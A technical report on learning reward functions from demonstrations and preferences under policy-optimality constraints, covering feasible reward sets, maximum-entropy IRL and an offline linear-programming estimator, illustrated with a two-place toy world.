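# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and preferences under policy-optimality constraints

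## Rewards, demonstrations and preferences: the basics

Reward learning uses human data to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of situation and action according to how good that action is in that situation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, can then search for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Some tasks have an obvious reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Few people could write one down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

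People can often show what they want, though, or recognise it when they see it. Learning a reward from recordings of someone doing the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had spent more than a decade using similar mathematics to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. In a second approach, a person compares two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. This approach became prominent through language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

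The methods in this report infer a reward function from demonstrations, preferences or both, and they require that function to have a definite relation to optimal behaviour.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The next state $s'$ follows with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

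A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is its total reward with later steps counting for less:

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on, so that

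$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from the start. This holds if, in every state, no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses.

The last object is less familiar, and most of the later mathematics rests on it. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it as

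$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The sum of each share times the reward of its pair is the policy's expected return times $1-\gamma$, in effect its average reward per step. For a fixed policy, this sum is a linear function of the reward, so "this policy does at least as well as that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown numbers $r(s,a)$. Computers handle very large systems of such inequalities well.

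### A world with two places

The running example is a world with two places, A and B. At A the agent can stay or go to B, and at B it can stay or return to A. Moves always succeed, the discount factor is 0.9, and every run starts at A. A reward function for this world is a list of four numbers, always in the order A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return.

The demonstrator goes to B and stays there. It makes the move once, at step zero, so going has a share of $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. It stays at B at every later step, so staying has a share of $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. The same arithmetic gives the occupancy measures of the two other behaviours possible here for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

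| Behaviour | A-stay | A-go | B-stay | B-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator: go to B, stay there | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay at A for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle between A and B | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 |

The reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) gives 0.5 for staying at A, 1 for staying at B and nothing for moving between them. Under this reward, the demonstrator averages $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ per step, a return of 9. Staying at A averages 0.5, a return of 5, and shuttling earns nothing. With the demonstrator's policy, B has value 10 and A has value 9. At A, the Q-value of going to B is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and that of staying one step longer is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.6$. At B, the Q-value of staying is 10 and that of returning to A is 8.1. The demonstrator chooses the action with the higher Q-value in both states, so its behaviour is optimal for this reward.

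It is also optimal for the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), where staying at A gives zero reward. The demonstrator's return is 9 under both rewards, and an observer could not tell from the demonstrator's behavior which reward is right.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and fixed datasets

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ produced by someone doing the task. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one trajectory, or one short clip, is better than another, written $\tau^1 \succ \tau^2$. Data are offline when the learner has only data collected beforehand and cannot try anything new in the environment. This is usual in medicine and driving, where experimenting is dangerous. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two offline datasets, one of expert trajectories and one of trajectory pairs, each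 labelled with a human's choice. In the two-place world, an offline learner with only the demonstrator's recordings would have no record of where A-stay or B-return leads.

Human judges are not consistent, so most work on preferences assumes a formula for the noise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a clip. Then

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau^1)}}{e^{R(\tau^1)} + e^{R(\tau^2)}}.$$

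The log-odds of preferring the first clip equal its total reward minus the second clip's. If the totals are equal, the probability of preferring the first clip is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first clip's total is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Many versions multiply the totals by a constant that sets how reliable the judge is, and some discount the rewards within a clip.

Real people depart from the formula in ways that go beyond noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates judges who give most weight to the end of a clip, skip a question when neither clip shows anything worthwhile, call near-ties equal, or make mistakes. Two leading algorithms of the time handled skipped questions and declared ties fairly well, but they often did badly when some answers were wrong.

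### What each kind of data adds

If the demonstrator is optimal, a demonstration amounts to a very large number of comparisons, each showing that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as some alternative, including alternatives that were never recorded. These comparisons do not rank the alternatives against each other. A preference can compare any two clips, good or bad, and the judge need not be able to do the task. However, it covers only those two clips, and both may be far from optimal.

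The two-place world shows both gaps. Suppose a judge compares "stay at A, stay at A" with "go to B, return to A". Under (0.5, 0, 1, 0) the totals are 1 and 0, so a Bradley-Terry judge picks the first clip 73% of the time. Under (0, 0, 1, 0) both totals are 0, so the judge picks each clip half the time. Enough answers to this question will therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no number of demonstrations could do. But the answers fit (0.5, 0, 0, 0) as well as they fit (0.5, 0, 1, 0), and under (0.5, 0, 0, 0) the best plan is never to leave A. The demonstration rules out that reward, because the demonstrator would be earning nothing when a return of 5 was available.

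Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) saw much the same pattern in *MAVRL* when they inferred rewards on a ten-by-ten grid, once from two demonstrations and once from 256 comparisons. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but not in large parts of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the resulting reward could be too high on squares that trajectories often merely passed through. The feedback came from a simulation with a known reward, which makes the errors easy to measure but leaves out any peculiarities of human judges.

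### Why not simply copy the demonstrator?

For many purposes, it is enough to copy the expert. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a policy that predicts the recorded action from each recorded state. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, show that under the usual model of a slightly random expert, this is strictly easier than recovering the reward, because any solution to the reward problem also solves the imitation problem, but not vice versa. They recommend cloning if the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment.

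Inferring a reward becomes useful when the environment changes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts a driver trained by behavioral cloning, which learns to turn right at a particular intersection, with a learner that picks up the features of the route that mattered to the expert. Ng and Russell make the general claim strongly, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

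Suppose the road from A to B deteriorates, so that each attempt to go succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the agent at A. A copy of the demonstrator keeps trying, and its return under the reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) falls from 9 to about 0.83 because it spends most of its time on failed attempts. A planner given the reward recomputes the best policy, stays at A and gets a return of 5.

Experiments support this, at least in simulation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 test in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a four-legged walking robot. A controller from a leading imitation method failed completely, but a reward learned on the intact robot was good enough to train a new crawling gait. Baur and colleagues changed the gravity and wind in a lunar-landing task and found that the cloned policy degraded severely, while policies retrained on rewards learned from demonstrations,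 or from several kinds of feedback together, performed much better. Rawat and Rust also report a practical use, in which a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

Transfer to a new setting is the best reason for inferring a reward, but it is also where picking the wrong one does the most damage. On the bad road, the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) makes it right to keep trying, since staying at A is then worth nothing. Both rewards explain the demonstration perfectly, but they lead to opposite plans. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this difficulty.

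### Tying the reward to optimal behaviour

A policy-optimality constraint is the requirement that some specified behaviour earn as much, under the inferred reward, as any behaviour could. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measure the shortfall with a suboptimality gap,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{d'} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d'(s,a) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d(s,a),$$

where $d'$ ranges over all occupancy measures possible in the environment. The behaviour is optimal exactly when the gap is zero. Under (0.5, 0, 1, 0) the gap is 0 for the demonstrator, 0.4 for staying at A and 0.9 for shuttling. A looser version of the constraint allows a gap of up to some small number, which makes room for an imperfect demonstrator or for errors of estimation.

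*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats every kind of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. "The expert is optimal" confines the reward to one set and "this clip is no better than that one" confines it to another, so given both, the reward must lie where the sets overlap. Ordinary preference learning, by contrast, fits a reward to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and looks for a good policy separately, so the fitting doesn't consider what behaviour the reward would lead to. The common practice of training on demonstrations first and then adjusting the reward on preferences doesn't guarantee that the demonstrations still influence the final reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that the second stage may erase information found only in the demonstrations.

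Two families of methods build in the policy-optimality constraint. The first applies it to the demonstrator. It keeps every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and uses preferences to narrow the set. The 2024 paper by Kim, Zhang and colleagues does this with linear programming, which is optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. This approach needs no formula for how experts or judges make mistakes, but it leaves many rewards when a user generally wants one. The second family applies the constraint to the learner's own policy, and trains one reward model and one policy together as a two-level problem. An inner optimisation finds the best policy for the current reward, and an outer one adjusts the reward according to how well that policy fits the human data. This produces a single reward and a matching policy, but it requires solving one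 optimisation inside another and, usually, assuming a specific model of how people choose.

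## Which rewards make the demonstrated behaviour optimal

Even an observer who knows the demonstrator's exact policy and where every action leads cannot work out the reward, as the two-place world showed. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Kalman asked whether the cost that an optimal control policy minimises can be worked out from the policy.

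*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives the standard definition of the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. A learner with only a sample of demonstrations has to estimate this set, but its shape is easier to see when the policy and the dynamics are known.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set for a simple case, in which the reward depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of state rewards, $P_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ the identity matrix. The demonstrator's values are then $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, and the policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

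$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Each row of this inequality corresponds to one state and requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one $a$ leads to. The immediate reward drops out because both actions start from the same state.

In the two-place world, let $x$ be the reward for being at A and $y$ the reward for being at B. The demonstrator's values are $10y$ at B and $x + 9y$ at A, and both rows reduce to $y \ge x$. We can therefore infer from the demonstration only that the reward at B is at least as large as the reward at A.

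A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing a reward that separates the demonstrated policy from the others as widely as possible. Any such method selects from the set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities, and this set is larger when the reward can depend on the action as well as the state.

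### Planning as a linear program

On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, linear programming can test whether a reward makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal using a few hundred comparisons. Comparing the demonstrator's return with that of every other policy is infeasible, because the grid has $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$.

The first step is to describe all possible occupancy measures at once. Let $\mu_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the discounted time that flows in from elsewhere:

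$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, d(s',a').$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies this equation in every state. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy it are the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives that policy's action probabilities. (In states with a total of zero, any action will do.) Planning therefore means maximising $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ subject to these equations and $d \ge 0$. In the two-place world, with each name standing for the share of time spent on that pair, the equations are

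$$\text{A-stay} + \text{A-go} = 0.1 + 0.9\,(\text{A-stay} + \text{B-return}),$$
$$\text{B-stay} + \text{B-return} = 0.9\,(\text{A-go} + \text{B-stay}).$$

The demonstrator's shares, (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0), satisfy both.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. The dual of the planning problem has one unknown $v(s)$ per state:

$$\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

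These constraints make $v(s)$ an upper bound on what anyone can earn from $s$, and minimising pushes the bound down to the optimal value. (Kim, Zhang and colleagues call this problem the primal and the planning problem the dual, which changes nothing.)

To connect the two problems, write $\delta(s,a)$ for the slack in a constraint, the amount by which its left side exceeds its right. Multiply each slack by $d(s,a)$, add up, and use the flow equations to simplify. The result is

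$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\delta(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The right side is the duality gap, the difference between the upper bound and the policy's return. The left side cannot be negative, so neither can the gap. If the gap is zero, the policy's return equals the upper bound, so the policy must be optimal. Conversely, strong duality, a standard theorem of linear programming, guarantees that for any optimal policy, some $v$ makes the gap zero.

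A reward is therefore feasible exactly when some $v$ satisfies all the dual constraints and makes the gap zero for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. With that measure fixed, both conditions are jointly linear in $r$ and $v$. For the ten-by-ten grid, they give 400 inequalities and one equation in 500 unknowns. The learner does not have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

When the gap is zero, every term on the left of the identity is zero, so the slack is zero on every pair the demonstrator visits. It can be any non-negative number on the other pairs. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses this property, known as complementary slackness, to describe the set of rewards that make the behaviour optimal, for continuous states and actions and for demonstrators who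 randomise. Earlier linear-programming formulations mostly covered demonstrators who always take the same action in a given state.

Kamoutsi and colleagues require the policy to be optimal from the given starting distribution, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* has no starting distribution and requires the policy to be optimal in every state. Someone who starts at A and never leaves satisfies the first, weaker requirement regardless of what they would have done at B. The definitions agree in the running example because the demonstrator visits both places.

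### Two inequalities for the two-place world

From here on, let each name stand for the reward of that pair. The demonstrator visits A-go and B-stay, so the slack on both is zero:

$$v(B) = \text{B-stay} + 0.9\,v(B), \qquad v(A) = \text{A-go} + 0.9\,v(B).$$

Solving these gives $v(B) = 10\,\text{B-stay}$ and $v(A) = \text{A-go} + 9\,\text{B-stay}$. Put these values into the constraints for the two unvisited pairs, and the whole feasible set comes down to

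$$\text{A-stay} \le 0.1\,\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-stay} \qquad \text{(the A inequality)},$$
$$\text{B-return} + 0.9\,\text{A-go} \le 1.9\,\text{B-stay} \qquad \text{(the B inequality)}.$$

The A inequality holds when staying at A forever earns no more than the demonstrator does, and the B inequality holds when shuttling earns no more than the demonstrator does.

| Reward (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return) | A inequality | B inequality | Feasible? |
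|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 ≤ 0.9 | 0 ≤ 1.9 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 ≤ 0.9 | 0 ≤ 1.9 | Yes |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 ≤ 0 fails | 0 ≤ 0 | No |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 ≤ 0.1 | 0.9 ≤ 0 fails | No |
| (−1, 0, 0, −1) | −1 ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| (0.9, 0, 1, 1.9) | 0.9 ≤ 0.9 | 1.9 ≤ 1.9 | Yes |

Under the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), the demonstrator enjoys the trip to B. This reward does not make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, because someone who enjoyed the trip would go back and make it again. The reward (−1, 0, 0, −1) does make it optimal, even though nothing about B is good under it and the demonstrator is only avoiding two unpleasant actions.

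The reward in the last row is degenerate even though its values look like real preferences, because staying at A, settling at B and shuttling all average exactly 0.9 per step. A learner that excluded only zero or constant rewards would accept it.

### The set as a cone

The two flow equations leave two of the four shares free, so the possible occupancy measures form a triangle. Its corners are settling at B, staying at A and shuttling, the three behaviours from the earlier example. In larger problems, the occupancy measures form a polytope, the same kind of flat-sided shape in more dimensions. A reward defines a direction in this space, and the best policy's occupancy measure is the point of the polytope furthest in that direction.

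The feasible rewards are the directions in which no point lies further than the demonstrator's. Geometers call this set the normal cone at that point. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues write it as

$$N(d_E) = \Big\{\, r : \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(d_E(s,a) - d(s,a)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every possible } d \,\Big\},$$

where $d_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In the triangle, the edge from the demonstrator's corner to "stay at A" gives the A inequality, and the edge to "shuttle" gives the B inequality. The set is a cone because doubling a feasible reward, or adding two feasible rewards together, always gives another feasible reward.

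Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the cone into two kinds of change, starting from zero. One kind is potential shaping. Choose any number $\eta(s)$ for each state and add

$$\eta(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\eta(s')$$

to the reward. The agent receives $\eta(s)$ on leaving a state and pays the discounted $\eta(s')$ for the state it enters, so along any trajectory the payments cancel except for $\eta$ at the start. Every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. The other kind of change is to lower the reward of any pair the demonstrator never visits, which makes the road not taken look worse.

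Together these changes produce every feasible reward. In the two-place world, shaping with $\eta(A) = 9$ and $\eta(B) = 10$ turns the zero reward into the disguised reward (0.9, 0, 1, 1.9). Lowering A-stay by 0.4 and B-return by 1.9 then gives (0.5, 0, 1, 0). These two reductions are the slacks. Each equals the Q-value of the demonstrator's action minus that of the alternative, which is $9 - 8.6$ in A and $10 - 8.1$ in B.

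Requiring the demonstrated behaviour to be exactly optimal also fails badly when the demonstrator makes occasional mistakes. Suppose that in each place the demonstrator takes the usual action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. All four pairs are then visited, so all four slacks must be zero. Only the shaping rewards remain, and they make every behaviour equally good, so a demonstrator who clearly prefers B but sometimes slips appears to have no preferences.

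### Three meanings of "the demonstrator is optimal"

Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness lists three common assumptions about a demonstrator, each with its own feasible set of rewards. The demonstrator may be exactly optimal, optimal within a tolerance, or optimal for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness.

If we assume that the demonstrator acts exactly optimally, we do not need to model mistakes. This assumption suits a machine controller or a solved game. For people, it is plausible only in simple, well-practised tasks, and the case of the erratic demonstrator shows how badly it can fail elsewhere.

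With a tolerance $\epsilon$, the duality gap must be at most $\epsilon$ instead of zero, and the constraints stay linear. Under the reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0), the erratic demonstrator averages about 0.74 per step where 0.9 was possible, so a tolerance of 0.2 keeps this reward and a tolerance of 0.1 excludes it. The user only needs to supply a bound on the total reward lost to mistakes.

That bound is in units of reward, however, and the data do not determine the reward's scale. With a tolerance of 0.1 and the original demonstrator, who never slips, the reward (0.5, 0, 0, 0) is excluded because the demonstrator falls short of optimal by 0.5. Scaling the reward down to (0.1, 0, 0, 0) reduces the shortfall to 0.1, which is within the tolerance, although never leaving A is optimal under both rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one before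 they apply any tolerance. Both rewards then become (1, 0, 0, 0), with a shortfall of 1.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) also considers a demonstrator whose shortfall is known to lie between a lower and an upper limit. A lower limit above zero excludes the zero reward, under which every shortfall is zero. With such a limit, the average of two feasible rewards may not be feasible, so a single linear program can no longer describe the feasible set. It is also hard to imagine knowing such a limit without already knowing a good deal about the reward.

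### Maximum entropy: treating slips as evidence

The third assumption comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which proposed a probabilistic model of demonstrations. In models of this kind, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$ when actions have deterministic outcomes. In effect, the demonstrator chooses between trajectories the way a Bradley-Terry judge chooses between clips.

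The version that Cao and colleagues analyse gives the demonstrator a bonus for unpredictability. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. At every step the demonstrator collects the reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, for some positive number $\lambda$. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

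where $Q$ and $V$ now include future bonuses. Every action has some probability, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: an action whose Q-value is lower by $\lambda$ is about 2.7 times less likely. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the demonstrator approaches ordinary optimality.

Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards which lead to a given policy of this kind are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

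with one reward for each choice of the function $v$. Counting explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, because they must sum to one, and this leaves $n$ numbers free. The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping, so shaping is the only ambiguity left. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to very general state and action spaces, where changes to the reward on pairs that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero are undetectable too. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from the rewards compatible with such a demonstrator, and adds a least-squares rule for selecting one.

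For the erratic demonstrator, with $\lambda = 1$, the two inequalities become equations:

$$0.1\,\text{A-go} + 0.9\,\text{B-stay} - \text{A-stay} = \log 9 \approx 2.2,$$
$$1.9\,\text{B-stay} - 0.9\,\text{A-go} - \text{B-return} = \log 9 \approx 2.2.$$

Exact optimality required these differences to be at least zero for the demonstrator who never slips. The entropy model sets them equal to the log of the odds of the usual action, which are 9 to 1 here. This rules out the zero reward and any other reward that makes all behaviours equally good. The rewards (−1.3, 0, 1, −0.3) and (−2.3, −0.1, −0.1, −2.3) are both feasible, up to rounding. The second is the logarithm of the policy. Both produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from that behaviour whether the demonstrator values being at B or just likes the usual actions.

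The model also makes it possible to distinguish (0.5, 0, 1, 0) from (0, 0, 1, 0), which no number of exactly optimal demonstrations could do. With $\lambda = 1$, a demonstrator at A leaves for B at each step with probability a little under one half under the first reward and about two thirds under the second. Counting how often the demonstrator stays at A is therefore enough to decide between the two rewards.

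This extra information comes from the strong assumption that how often a demonstrator makes a mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this assumption fails for a demonstrator who acts at random a fixed share of the time, however much reward is at stake. Such a person's behaviour shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. If they choose at random on a fifth of their steps in the two-place world, they produce the 90–10 pattern, and the entropy model infers a difference of 2.2 in both places, whatever the true differences are. Doubling $\lambda$ also doubles the inferred differences. The model therefore needs people whose errors follow a particular curve, with the same steepness in every state.

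The feasible set depends on the shape of the penalty as well as on whether the policy is random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy bonus with any convex penalty on the occupancy measure and show that the feasible set is always the penalty's gradient (or its subgradients, where it has a kink) plus the normal cone. With no penalty, the feasible set is just the normal cone, as in the triangle example. With entropy, no action has zero probability, so only the shaping part of the cone remains.

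How much an observer can learn about the reward depends on the penalty. Suppose a demonstrator in a single state chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the demonstrator takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the difference of 2. With a squared penalty, the demonstrator always takes the better action, and would do the same if the worse one were worth any amount below 0. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* claims that its identifiability result extends to any strongly convex, differentiable penalty. The squared penalty is both, so the claim seems too broad without the further condition that every action keeps a nonzero probability.

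An observer who doesn't know about a constraint on the demonstrator can infer the wrong rewards even when the entropy model is right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the same two actions and forbid the demonstrator from choosing the better one more than three quarters of the time. The demonstrator chooses it exactly that often, so the observer sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers that the actions' rewards differ by 1.1 instead of 2.

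## Estimating the set of rewards from a fixed dataset

An offline learner has only recordings of the demonstrator, and does not know the demonstrator's policy or where each action leads. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the set of feasible rewards from $N$ independent recordings, each $H$ steps long. The method keeps the linear structure of the exact problem. The paper also gives a bound on the demonstrator's suboptimality under every reward in the estimated set, but the proof has a gap that matters most when the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

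### From recordings to a polyhedron

The learner begins by counting. If $N_h(s,a)$ recordings take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the estimated occupancy measure is

$$\hat d_e(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h N_h(s,a).$$

If we also count the next state, we get $\hat d_e(s,a,s')$, the estimated share of time spent taking $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$. These shares add up to $1-\gamma^H$ instead of 1 because the recordings stop after $H$ steps. In the two-place world, twenty steps of the usual demonstrator give 0.1 for A-go and 0.78 for B-stay. The remaining 0.12 is the share of the unrecorded later steps.

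The next step is to describe every other behaviour relative to the demonstrator. Let $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_e(s,a)$ be the ratio of its share to the demonstrator's, and let $u(s,a) = r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a)$ be the reward weighted by the demonstrator's share. The average reward per step is then the sum of $u$ times $w$, and the demonstrator's own ratios are all 1. Where the demonstrator's share is zero, Kim, Zhang and colleagues set the ratio to zero. The flow equations become

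$$\sum_a d_e(s,a)\,w(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d_e(s',a',s)\,w(s',a').$$

The unknown transition probabilities now enter only through $d_e(s',a',s)$, which the learner can estimate by counting transitions in the dataset. This rescaling comes from work on learning good policies from fixed datasets when the rewards are known, in particular *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022).

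With estimates in place of the true shares, the equations no longer hold exactly, even for the demonstrator. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore allow violations. In the version they use in their experiments, the violations summed over all states may be at most $\epsilon_x$. In the dual problem, this adds $\epsilon_x$ times the largest absolute value of $v$ to the upper bound on what anyone can earn. They also allow a duality gap of up to $\epsilon_g$, partly to absorb estimation errors and partly to make room for a demonstrator who is only nearly optimal. The estimated set consists of all $u$ and $v$ that satisfy

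$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) + \epsilon_x \max_s |v(s)| - \sum_{s,a} u(s,a) \le \epsilon_g,$$
$$\hat d_e(s,a)\,v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} \hat d_e(s,a,s')\,v(s') \ge u(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s,a,$$
$$-\hat d_e(s,a) \le u(s,a) \le \hat d_e(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s,a.$$

The first line limits the duality gap, the second makes $v$ an upper bound on value, and the third keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Dividing $u$ by $\hat d_e$ recovers the reward. A pair that never occurs in the recordings gets a reward of zero.

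All these conditions are linear or can be made linear with one extra variable, so the set is a convex polyhedron. A learner can add preferences as further linear constraints and use a second linear program to select a single reward. The set contains the zero reward however small $\epsilon_g$ is, so it is never empty.

### The error bound

Theorem 3.3 of the paper compares the demonstrator with every possible occupancy measure whose ratios $w$ are all at most some number $B$. For any reward $r$ in the estimated set, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, none of these rivals averages more than $\epsilon$ per step above the demonstrator, where

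$$\epsilon = \epsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^H + (1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2nk}{N}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

for $n$ states and $k$ actions. The experiments in the paper use 10 states, 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, recordings of 20 steps, $B = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which give the values below.

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
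| $\epsilon_g$ | Tolerance chosen by the user | typically $0.01/\sqrt N$ |
| $(1+B)\gamma^H$ | Steps after the recordings end | 36.2 |
| Third term | Chance variation in the demonstrator's return | $1.4/\sqrt N$ |
| Fourth term | Chance variation in the rivals' returns | $702/\sqrt N$ |

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so two behaviours can differ by at most 2 per step. The truncation term alone is 18 times that maximum, and more recordings do not reduce it. The term is this large because 36% of discounted time falls after step 20 at this discount factor, and it includes that missing share once for the demonstrator and $B$ times for a rival whose behaviour the learner reconstructs by scaling up the demonstrator's.

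Longer recordings reduce the truncation term quickly. With 100 steps it falls to 0.6, but it then takes about 600,000 recordings to bring the whole bound below 2, where it starts to rule anything out. A bound of 0.1 takes about 480 million recordings of 149 steps. Choosing a smaller $B$ requires less data. The demonstrator in these experiments takes each action at least 48% of the time, so if no policy can raise a state's share of time by more than half, a $B$ of about 3 is enough. The truncation term is then 1.5, which is still most of the possible range.

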